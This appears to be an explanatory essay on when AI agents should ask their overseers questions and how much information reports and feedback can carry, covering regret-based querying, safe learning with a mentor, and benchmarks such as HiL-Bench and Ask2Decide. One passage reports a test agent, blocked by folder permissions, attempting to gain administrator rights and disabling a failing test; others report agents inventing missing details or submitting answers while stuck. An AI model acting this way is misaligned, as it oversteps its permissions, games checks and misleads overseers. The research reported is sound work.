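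The agent now asks whether the loss would be at least 110, the midpoint of the range. If the answer is yes, keeping the folder is certainly right and the regret falls to zero. If the answer is no, deleting has an expected value between +7 and −2, so the agent deletes the folder with a worst-case regret of 2. Under a more cautious rule called maximin, which compares actions only by their worst possible value, the agent would still keep the folder, passing up a possible gain of 7 to avoid a possible loss of 2.

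With many unknown rewards, the agent must also choose which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier's method favours rewards that have a wide range of possible values and that the agent would receive often, either under its current policy or under the rival policy that would make it look worst. They tested the method on 20 small random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions and a nearly optimal one in fewer than 50. 68% of the original uncertainty remained, because the agent had asked nothing about most of the rewards. Always halving the widest range left only 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

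The method needed even fewer questions per reward in a test on sharing computing resources between two servers. The benefit of an allocation was the sum of the benefits to each server, so one answer could apply to many situations. The method asked about 12% of the 900 rewards, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions.

The agent still has to know how its actions affect the world, and these tests assumed that every answer was correct. A wider starting range can also take more questions to narrow. If the records agent had set the top of its range at 2,000 to be safe, and the true loss was 60, it would have needed four midpoint questions instead of one before it was willing to delete the folder.

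### Training an agent to stay within a budget

Nobody can write out a table of thresholds for most real tasks, so an agent has to learn when to ask. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a helper model to decide at each step whether a small language model should get help with a simulated household task. The help came from a stronger model or a search procedure. The training had three stages:

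1. The researchers ran practice tasks with help arriving at random, at rates from never to every step. They recorded what happened next and trained a model to estimate the chance of success from each situation.
2. They set a price for each request and calculated the best policy at that price. It asks for help when the extra chance of success exceeds the price multiplied by the extra requests, including any that follow later. They then adjusted the price until the expected number of requests fitted the budget.
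3. They trained the helper model to imitate those decisions on new tasks.

The penalty for asking a question in the second stage serves the same purpose as the threshold in the folder example. The calculation reuses the recorded practice runs, so the researchers could change the budget without collecting more data.

On the harder tasks, the small model succeeded 30% of the time alone and 67.5% of the time with help from the stronger model at every step, which took 7.8 requests per task. With the trained helper, it succeeded 62.5% of the time with about one request. Asking at random about as often gave 47.5%. There were only 40 test tasks, so the small model solved two fewer tasks with the trained helper than with constant help, and six more than with random requests.

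Asking whenever the task looked difficult gave only 42.5%. Help briefly made the situation easier, but then the small model took over and got stuck again, which triggered another request. A difficult moment is a good time to ask only if the agent can use the help afterwards.

This budget is an average, so some tasks can use more than their share. The calculation also underestimated how often the agent would request help. With the middle penalty per request, it predicted 0.8 requests per task and the agent made 1.0. With the lowest penalty, it predicted 1.1 and the agent made 2.2. Such overruns might be tolerable when the helper is another model, but a person who has agreed to answer ten questions needs a firm cap. Answering the random requests in the first stage would also take a lot of a person's time.

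A budget can limit the length of answers as well as the number of questions. *Learning to Ask* (2026) describes a small model trained to consult a larger one under such a limit. When the limit was tight, the small model mostly told the larger one to keep its answer short. As the limit rose, the small model increasingly asked about the whole original task, although nobody had told it what kind of question to ask.

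### Can a few questions prevent a catastrophe?

The methods described so far aim for good results on average, or for a small worst-case regret about what the overseer wants. An agent that can do irreparable harm needs a stronger guarantee. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

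They first prove that the problem has no general solution. If the proportion of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help falls towards zero as tasks get longer, there are environments in which the mentor would never cause a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly will.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. Suppose a task has a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 sections, each risky action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 risky actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

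The second result is much more hopeful. Both the regret and the proportion of steps on which the agent asks can fall to zero as the task gets longer, under these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. The class in the hopeless example is too rich for this, because it allows any pattern of safe actions across the sections.
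- Advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from one situation in another, the added risk is at most a constant multiplied by the distance between them. This is called local generalisation.
- The agent can measure how far its situation is from those it has already asked about.
- The mentor answers whenever the agent asks.

The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor what to do, at random times, and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended its proposed action in a similar situation.

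The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each can do. Learning from the mentor keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Suppose a single number describes each situation and the task has a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks up to about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of about 1%.

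A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may also avoid it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to earning reward when some actions have permanent effects. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that traps itself early gets no credit for doing well within the trap. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking still falls to zero.

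The rate of questions can fall very slowly. By the formula in this later paper, again ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when one number describes each situation and about 530,000 when ten numbers do. Real situations usually need far more than ten. The agent also needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with some existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

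*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when it is too uncertain about how the world works. The paper proves that the agent's average regret relative to its best mentor falls to zero, and that the agent, when acting on its own, will not trigger any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has done so. The agent reasons over a universal set of hypotheses, and finding a version that a computer could run remains future work.

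None of these guarantees covers an agent that has used up a fixed budget of questions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor that can either act or safely abstain. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. Abstaining gains nothing, and the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. If the agent acts on its first case without checking how unfamiliar the case is, its expected loss can be infinite.

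A cautious agent that starts with familiar cases and gradually acts on less familiar ones can do well if the cases keep coming from the same distribution. If every case is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn and should always abstain, which for the records agent would mean keeping every folder.

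## Do current AI agents ask the right questions?

Few agents in use today calculate the value of a question before asking it, as Dong and colleagues' algorithm does. Most rely on a language model to judge whether to ask. Models did this very poorly in tests from spring 2026 and much better by December, but capable models still struggle to tell which missing facts matter.

### Noticing that something is missing

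In April 2026, the data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, describes how they took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each. Of these gaps, 42% are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

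Agents find most gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, asked about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could read just the task.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, a language model with a list of the hidden facts. If a question targets a gap, the colleague gives the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, because a test can otherwise reward good guessing. In a medical test called MediQ, for example, a model with 30 billion parameters gets 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete information it starts with, according to Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*

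HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about. An agent that asks nothing scores zero. If a task has five gaps, an agent that asks one good question has perfect precision but 20% recall, so it scores 33%. An agent that asks fifty questions and uncovers four of the gaps scores 14.5%, because only 8% of its questions are useful. One that uncovers four gaps with five questions scores 80%. The measure weights every gap equally, which suits HiL-Bench but not the records agent, whose questions differ greatly in value.

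With full information, the first models tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 4% to 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from about 77% to 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it had to ask, solving 39% of the database tasks but only 9% of the programming tasks. The drop is so steep partly because an agent needs every missing piece to succeed. If it has an independent 80% chance of finding each of four missing pieces, it finds all four only 41% of the time.

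Those results are now badly out of date. On 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 was at 80% in the ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and Grok 4.7 at 76%. Those three scores are close to what the spring models achieved with full information. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were both at 62%, and GPT-5.3-Codex was last at 4%. The percentages appear to be shares of tasks solved.

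Better models explain only part of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.6's own score went from 24% to 38%, presumably because the test or its set-up changed. But most of the improvement looks real, because Muse Wonder scores more than 40 points above Claude Opus 4.6 in the same ranking. A model near the top may still ask too many questions, since needless questions don't lower the share of tasks solved.

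### Knowing which facts matter

Every missing fact in HiL-Bench is essential, so an agent is right to ask about all of them. In real work, many missing facts make no difference. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which ones matter. Its test, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records, while a simulated operator knows what is different today. The operator answers only questions about a specific person, vehicle or other item, so the agent can't simply ask whether there is anything else it should know.

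A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan, computes how much each hidden fact could matter. It uses minimax regret, as Regan and Boutilier did for unknown rewards:

Δ = min over *x* of max [loss of *x* if the fact holds, loss of *x* if it does not]

Here *x* is a plan. The loss measures how much worse the plan is than the best one, as a proportion, and can't go above 1. A plan that nobody could carry out also has a loss of 1. When the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, Δ is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

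In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today the deadline is 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this earlier deadline has a Δ of 0.353. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 today, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a fact like this a twin. An agent that asks about everything will learn twins as often as relevant facts, while an agent that thinks about its plan should learn relevant facts more often.

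Some facts matter only when the agent also knows others. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a Δ of zero on its own but 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts.

The researchers ran each task twice to separate failing to ask from failing to use the answer. In one run the agent had to ask for the hidden facts, and in the other it got them all at the start. An agent that plans badly even with all the facts has trouble with the planning itself, while one that plans well only when given the facts did not find out what it needed to know.

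| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all the facts | Loss when it had to ask | First plans that were unworkable | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

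GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had the facts, so its difficulty was in getting them. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions each time but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, no better than if it had picked facts at random. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trouble both getting the facts and planning with them, since its loss on those tasks was 0.59 even when it had all the facts.

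The agents could have used their own solver to plan with and without each fact they were unsure of, much as Jamieson and colleagues' seabed robot does before it sends a photograph. Tang and colleagues suggest this approach as a starting point for better agents.

An agent can also learn what it missed by submitting a plan that the operator rejects. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but two chances to revise cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. With one exchange a day, this would be a slow way to learn a fact that a single question could have revealed.

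Human operators may also leave out information the agent needs. When 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like these people. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague always gives the full answer to a relevant question, so its scores probably somewhat overstate how well agents would do with human operators.

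Ask2Decide ran each model only once on each task, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 11-point preference for relevant facts is uncertain. It also did not test the leaders of the HiL-Bench ranking. Its ban on general questions is artificial, because many overseers would happily answer "Is anything unusual today?" and that may be the best question available on a narrow channel.

### Making use of the answers

The Battleship experiment in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* shows that a good question does little for an agent that cannot use the answer. One player fires at hidden ships on a 64-square board, and a partner who can see the whole board may answer only yes or no. The player gets at most 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had language models play on the same boards.

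On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting every ship without wasting shots, Meta's small Llama 4 Scout got 0.37, GPT-4o got 0.45 and GPT-5 got 0.72. GPT-5 matched or beat the average person, while Llama 4 Scout won 8% of comparisons with human players. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. The two weaker models asked 14 or 15, and Llama 4 Scout tended to use them all at the start.

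The researchers then gave the weaker models a program that kept a large sample of possible boards and gave more weight to those that fitted the answers so far. It allowed for a 10% chance that any answer was wrong. The program helped in three ways:

- It picked the question with the greatest expected information gain from several that the model had written.
- It fired at the square most likely to contain a ship.
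- It asked a question only if the answer would make the next shot sufficiently more likely to hit.

Asking far more informative questions raised the two models' scores by less than 0.03 on its own. With all three kinds of help, Llama 4 Scout's score rose to 0.76 and it won 82% of comparisons with people. Most of the gap therefore came from how the models used the answers and when they asked questions. The method depends on generating possible boards, which is easy for Battleship, but nobody can list the possible states of a sales report in the same way.

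### Why agents don't ask

The first models tested on HiL-Bench failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps, although more than half of its questions were relevant. It rarely noticed that anything was missing and proceeded on confident guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant, often because they were too broad.

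In 45% of one class of its failures on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It had nobody to ask in those runs, but letting it ask someone lowered the figure by only about five percentage points.

Agents also keep working when they cannot finish the job. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 19,371 runs on software repairs, most with an added obstacle. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix code in a folder it had no permission to change. Within five steps, it had enough evidence that only a person could restore access. It kept trying to edit the folder, attempted to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test, stopping only when it ran out of steps.

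When a repair needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, usually within about the first ten steps. In a third of the runs, they still used up all 80 steps. In some of these, the agent may have had the evidence but failed to recognize that it needed help.

Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. They did not compare models with different training, but one of their experiments fits this explanation. When they gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, which signalled that not finishing was acceptable, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool hardly changed how Qwen3-Coder-30B behaved, because that model rarely used it. A few agents also handed over problems that trying again would have fixed.

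Elfeki and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. This scoring gives little weight to the human's time, whereas Min and colleagues' helper had to keep to a budget.

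The training raised Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on programming tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24% for databases and from 1% to 7% for programming. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other, so it had learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps. There were only 30 test tasks of each kind, so the model solved only about two more programming tasks than before.

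The software around a model can also discourage or prevent it from asking questions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave HiL-Bench tasks to commercial coding agents, which hardly used their built-in tools for asking questions. Some products strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work. Forceful instructions to ask, together with a new question tool, raised Codex's questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7 and its share of tasks solved from 7% to 53%.

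Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improved only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions the researchers found. It tended to infer answers from the existing code, and did better when the instructions forbade this. The ban works in HiL-Bench because the researchers made sure the code did not contain the answers. In ordinary projects, the code often does contain them, so an agent under the same ban would ask its overseer questions it could have answered itself.

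The standard HiL-Bench instructions tell every model that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should ask when stuck, so a product without such instructions may do much worse than its model's ranking suggests.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 real-world sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A second-hand summary by the software company Cosmic says that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

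When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague request 13% of the time. When users interrupted it, their most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

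Researchers outside Anthropic report less favourable results. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to share them. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises tests in which ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, especially in longer conversations, and agents tended to invent missing details.

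The two sets of usage data are more compatible than they look. Anthropic's main finding is that Claude Code asks more on harder tasks, which can be true even if it seldom asks overall. At Cosmic's figure of 16.4%, it would ask nothing in about five out of six turns on the hardest tasks. A correction also doesn't always mean that the agent should have asked something, since many corrections probably concern ordinary programming mistakes that no answer from the user would have prevented.

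## How much can a short report tell an overseer?

A report can be shorter if the overseer can live with some mistakes in it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the exact trade-off in 1959. It starts from a measure of distortion, a number for how much the overseer loses when a compressed report stands in for the full facts. The rate-distortion function then gives the fewest bits per item that can keep the average distortion at or below a chosen level *D*:

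R(*D*) = min I(*X*; *Y*), over all ways of reporting whose average distortion is at most *D*

Here *X* is the true state of an item and *Y* is its state according to the report. Their mutual information, I(*X*; *Y*), is the average number of bits gained about one by learning the other.

Suppose the records agent has now checked 1,000 folders and knows which ones people need. The overseer, who will do the deleting, knows only that each folder has a 10% chance of being needed. A plain list with one yes-or-no answer per folder takes 1,000 bits. Most folders will be unneeded, so good compression can shorten an exact list to about 469 bits on average.

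If every error counts equally, the function for these folders is:

R(*D*) = H(0.1) − H(*D*)

H(*p*) is the number of bits in a yes-or-no answer that has a probability *p* of being yes. An exact list uses H(0.1), or 0.469 bits per folder. Allowing 2% of the entries to be wrong saves H(0.02), or 0.141 bits per folder, so a report on all 1,000 folders needs only about 328 bits. If 10% may be wrong, the agent doesn't need to send a report, because the overseer can assume that every folder is unneeded and be wrong about only 100 of them.

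An overseer who acted on that assumption would delete all 100 needed folders.

### Weighting errors by the decision

The overseer's regret is a better measure of distortion. It is 200 for deleting a needed folder and 10 for keeping an unneeded one.

By this measure, the 328-bit report is poor. In the most compact report with 20 errors in 1,000 entries, about 18 of the errors mark a needed folder as unneeded, because leaving rare items off a list shortens it the most per error. The overseer then deletes those 18 folders, for a total regret of about 3,680.

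An agent that aims for low regret would instead err toward keeping too many folders. It could send a list of 200 folders to keep, including the 100 needed ones and 100 unneeded ones. The regret is then only 1,000, and the report takes about 269 bits.

A list of 200 folders can take fewer bits to send than an exact list of the 100 needed folders, because it doesn't matter which unneeded folders fill the other 100 places. Suppose the agent and overseer share a numbered catalogue of possible lists, each with 200 folders. The agent looks for any list that includes all the needed folders and sends its number. A catalogue of about 2^269 lists will almost always contain one that works.

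| Report | Bits | Needed folders deleted | Unneeded folders kept | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent, overseer keeps everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Weighted by regret | 269 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All errors count equally | 328 | 18 | 2 | 3,680 |
| Weighted by regret | 328 | 0 | 52 | 520 |
| Exact list | 469 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both reports are 328 bits long, the regret-weighted report has about a seventh of the loss of the equal-errors report. It could match the equal-errors report's loss with only about 118 bits.

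No computer could store 2^269 lists, so these figures are limits that practical methods can only approach. A simple method is to report on folders in pairs and keep both if either is needed. This takes about 351 bits and has a regret of 900. In theory, about 279 bits would be enough for that regret, but reporting in pairs still does far better than the equal-errors report and uses only 23 more bits.

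If the overseer must keep 300 of the folders for legal reasons, the agent can leave them out of an exact list and save about 141 bits.

All of this assumes that the agent wants the overseer to decide well, but an agent with aims of its own may not.

### Short for the link or short for the reader

A person cannot read a compressed code, so software has to unpack it first. The overseer then sees 200 names instead of 100, so the regret-weighted report takes fewer bits to send but more time to read. This hardly matters if software carries out the deletions. If the overseer has to read every name, the agent should count reading time instead of bits, and the exact list may well be the better one to send.

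An overseer may also be unable to use distinctions that the agent can make. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies a sender that can tell more situations apart than the receiver can. Suppose the sender would act differently in each of five situations that look the same to the receiver. A two-bit message has only four values, so it cannot always preserve the sender's intent.

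In one of Nixon's examples, a sender with 16 memory states can tell apart 781 kinds of history, and a receiver with one memory state can tell apart 289. If all kinds are equally common, the sender needs at least log₂(781/289), or about 1.4 bits per step, to make up the difference. When some situations are much more common than others, the required rate can be far lower, by a factor of up to 19 in Nixon's tests. The idea carries over to human overseers only loosely, since nobody can count the kinds of situation that a person tells apart.

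### Sending only the useful parts of a map

Pedram, Psomiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Aware Map Compression for Online Path-Planning*, apply rate-distortion theory to two simulated robots. A ground robot has to cross unknown terrain to a known destination, and can see only a patch of 5 by 5 map cells around itself. A drone sees a patch of 7 by 7 cells and sends the ground robot a compressed description of it. At each step, they do the following:

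1. The ground robot sends the drone its current planned route.
2. The drone gives each cell a weight, which is highest on the route and falls off with distance from it.
3. It chooses the description that minimises the ground robot's remaining uncertainty, weighted by cell, plus a penalty for each bit.
4. The ground robot updates its map and plans its route again.

The best description follows a rule called reverse water-filling. The penalty for each bit sets a level, and the drone sends nothing about any feature of the map whose weighted uncertainty is already below that level. For every other feature, it sends just enough bits to bring the weighted uncertainty down to the level. The number of bits is half the base-2 logarithm of the feature's weighted uncertainty divided by the level. If the level is 1, a feature with a weighted uncertainty of 16 gets two bits and a feature with 4 gets one.

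The ground robot also needs to know how the drone compressed the map. It can compute this itself, because the choice of compression depends on the routes of both robots and not on what the drone observed. The drone can therefore use all its bits to describe the terrain.

| Average bits per step | Steps to destination | Cost of the journey | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 424 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 28 | 390 | 72.6 | 10,900 |
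| 42 | 224 | 33.8 | 9,400 |
| 61 | 112 | 14.8 | 6,900 |
| Unlimited | 112 | 14.8 | Unlimited |

When the drone sent about 61 bits per step, the ground robot did as well as it did with perfect knowledge of everything the drone saw. At 28 bits per step, the journey took more than three times as long, so the drone sent more bits in total and the ground robot still took a much worse route.

At that tightest setting, the drone sent nothing between steps 60 and 95 because it could see nothing useful. An agent that reports to a person on a fixed schedule would have kept sending reports that made no difference.

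These figures come from one journey on one map. Pedram and colleagues also did not compare their method with one that weighted all cells equally, so it is unclear how much the weighting helped. The method is still a practical guide to design because it produces an actual message and is quick to compute. Spacecraft that rank their observations before sending them to Earth follow a similar principle.

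Weighting by the current plan gives a low weight to routes far from the planned one, so the drone may never mention one that is much better. Similarly, an agent that reports only what bears on its overseer's current plan may leave out a fact that would have led the overseer to drop the plan. Setting aside a few bits for surprises would reduce this risk.

### How little feedback is too little?

The uplink also limits how much human feedback can convey. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this feedback as a channel with two stages. A person first forms a judgement based on what they want, then expresses it as a rating, a correction or an answer. Neither stage can add information about what the person wants, so the narrower one limits how much the whole channel can carry.

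Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard result, to work out how often the agent must get the person's intention wrong. Suppose there are *M* equally likely intentions, each calling for a different action, and the feedback carries at most *C* bits about which intention the person has.

1. Before any feedback, the agent is missing log₂ *M* bits. For 1,024 intentions, this is 10 bits.
2. After the feedback, it is still missing at least log₂ *M* − *C* bits. With 3 bits of feedback, this is 7 bits.
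3. The agent now guesses, and is wrong with probability *P*. Someone could supply everything it is missing by first telling it whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and then naming the right intention if it was wrong, which takes at most log₂ *M* bits. On average this takes no more than 1 + *P* log₂ *M* bits.
4. The amount in step 3 must be at least as large as the amount in step 2, so *P* ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂ *M*.

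With 1,024 intentions and 3 bits of feedback, the agent's probability of error, *P*, is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

The agent will usually do much worse than the bound. If the feedback is a choice among eight options, it can narrow 1,024 intentions to 128 at best, and the agent's guess will be wrong 99.2% of the time. The bound is lower because it also covers uneven feedback. A person who explained everything 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing would also provide 3 bits on average, and the agent would be wrong about 70% of the time.

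The bound assumes that each intention calls for a different action. If the 1,024 intentions lead to only eight different actions, the overseer only needs to choose among eight options. An overseer may have complicated views about old files, but the records agent only has to know whether to delete a folder or keep it. A designer can therefore often avoid the bound by giving the agent fewer ways to act, without collecting more feedback.

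### Does more feedback help?

The number of labels, or pieces of feedback, does not appear in this bound, so Cao concludes that adding labels cannot lower the error rate as long as the capacity and the number of intentions stay the same.

This follows from the model, but the model is unusual in that each piece of feedback concerns a new intention, and the agent has to act on that intention after seeing only that piece. The agent can learn from past labels how to interpret feedback, but not what the person wants this time.

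In real work, the same intention usually comes up again and again. An overseer who wants to keep all signed contracts today will probably want the same next week. If the agent receives *n* pieces of feedback about a single intention, they can carry up to *nC* bits between them, and the bound becomes:

*P* ≥ 1 − (*nC* + 1) / log₂ *M*

| Answers about the same intention | Lowest error rate allowed by the bound | Lowest error rate with eight options per answer |
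|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 30% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Four well-chosen questions are enough to settle the matter. More labels can therefore help when an intention lasts and the agent remembers the answers.

Random mistakes by the overseer only slow down the agent's collection of information. An overseer who answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits per answer, so the agent needs at least about 19 answers to collect 10 bits.

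More feedback stops helping when the overseer's mistakes are not random. If the overseer cannot see any difference between two versions of a report, although one would mislead readers, no number of ratings from that overseer will show the agent which is better. Repeating a question also adds little if the overseer always gives the same answer, and old answers lose their value if the overseer's wishes change. Improving the feedback in these cases requires asking a different question, giving the overseer a better view of the facts, or asking another person.

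Cao also suggests that an agent trained too hard on limited feedback will learn the quirks of the people giving it, which would help explain why language models flatter their users. This is plausible, but the argument is purely mathematical, and people could reward flattery even through a high-capacity channel.

The biggest gap is the capacity itself, which Cao leaves to future work to measure, so the 3 bits in the example are an assumption. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second can't substitute for a measurement, because it covers everything a person processes while thinking. Somebody who considers a yes-or-no question for a minute may process 600 bits, but their answer gives the agent at most 1 bit. Without a measured capacity, a designer can't use the bound to predict an agent's error rate, but can still use it to rule out hopeless plans, such as trying to learn a thousand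 separate preferences from one thumbs-up.

### Agreement on many tasks

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers a group of humans and AI systems that have to agree on several tasks. For each task, they each estimate a score between 0 and 1, such as how harmful a particular response would be. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until every pair's estimates are probably within a tolerance ε of each other.

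Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of this many bits:

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

*M* is now the number of tasks and *N* is the number of participants, both human and AI. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the number of bits required, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. Greater precision adds relatively few bits, since tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number. More computing power would not lower the bound, because the bound already assumes participants who reason perfectly and can compute anything.

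The growth with the square of *N* comes from requiring everyone to agree with everyone else. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post about the work, Nayebi points out that people mostly need AI systems to agree with them, and care less whether the systems agree with each other. The number of bits then grows only in proportion to *N*. Nayebi therefore considers the number of tasks the more serious problem, and recommends that people agree on a small set of values for each use of AI instead of trying to convey all human values.

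In the comments on that post, a reader objects that an AI system may already have learned most of what it needs to know about human values from its training data, so people would only have to point it to the right part of that knowledge. Nayebi replies that training does not avoid the bound, because the system still has to get the bits from somewhere. The reader answers that some bits are much easier to get than others, and that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10^15 bits.

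The reader has the stronger argument when the channel is narrow, because information the agent has already learned from text takes up none of its overseer's time. When the agent and overseer start with similar beliefs, they may have few differences left to resolve, and the worst case need not arise.

Nayebi also describes a procedure that is guaranteed to reach agreement, but intends it as proof that agreement is possible, not as a recommendation. For two participants and one task, with the tolerance and the chance of failure both at 10%, the guarantee allows for more than a million messages, ignoring constants. A lower bound without its constant factor doesn't help in planning a day's questions either. These results show how the burden grows, which is a good reason to keep the list of tasks short, but an agent can't use them to decide what to ask.

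### Errors that grow

Some errors grow while the agent waits for a correction. According to the data-rate theorem in control theory, if an error grows by a factor of *a* each period, with *a* greater than 1, keeping it under control takes more than log₂ *a* bits of correction per period. For example, an error that doubles every hour requires more than one bit of correction per hour.

A vehicle that has drifted off course illustrates the reason. Suppose the vehicle cannot measure its own error and can narrow its position only to a range 1 metre wide. An hour later, the range has grown to 2 metres. With one bit, the overseer can indicate which half of the range the vehicle is in, which brings the uncertainty back to 1 metre. One bit an hour is therefore just enough to keep the uncertainty from growing over time.

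One bit an hour is no longer enough once anything else adds uncertainty. If the range doubles every hour and wind adds another metre, a 1-metre range grows to 3 metres, and one bit cuts it to 1.5. An hour later it is 4 metres wide and one bit cuts it to 2, so the range left after each correction keeps growing. With two bits an hour, the overseer can divide the range into quarters, and it settles at half a metre after each correction.

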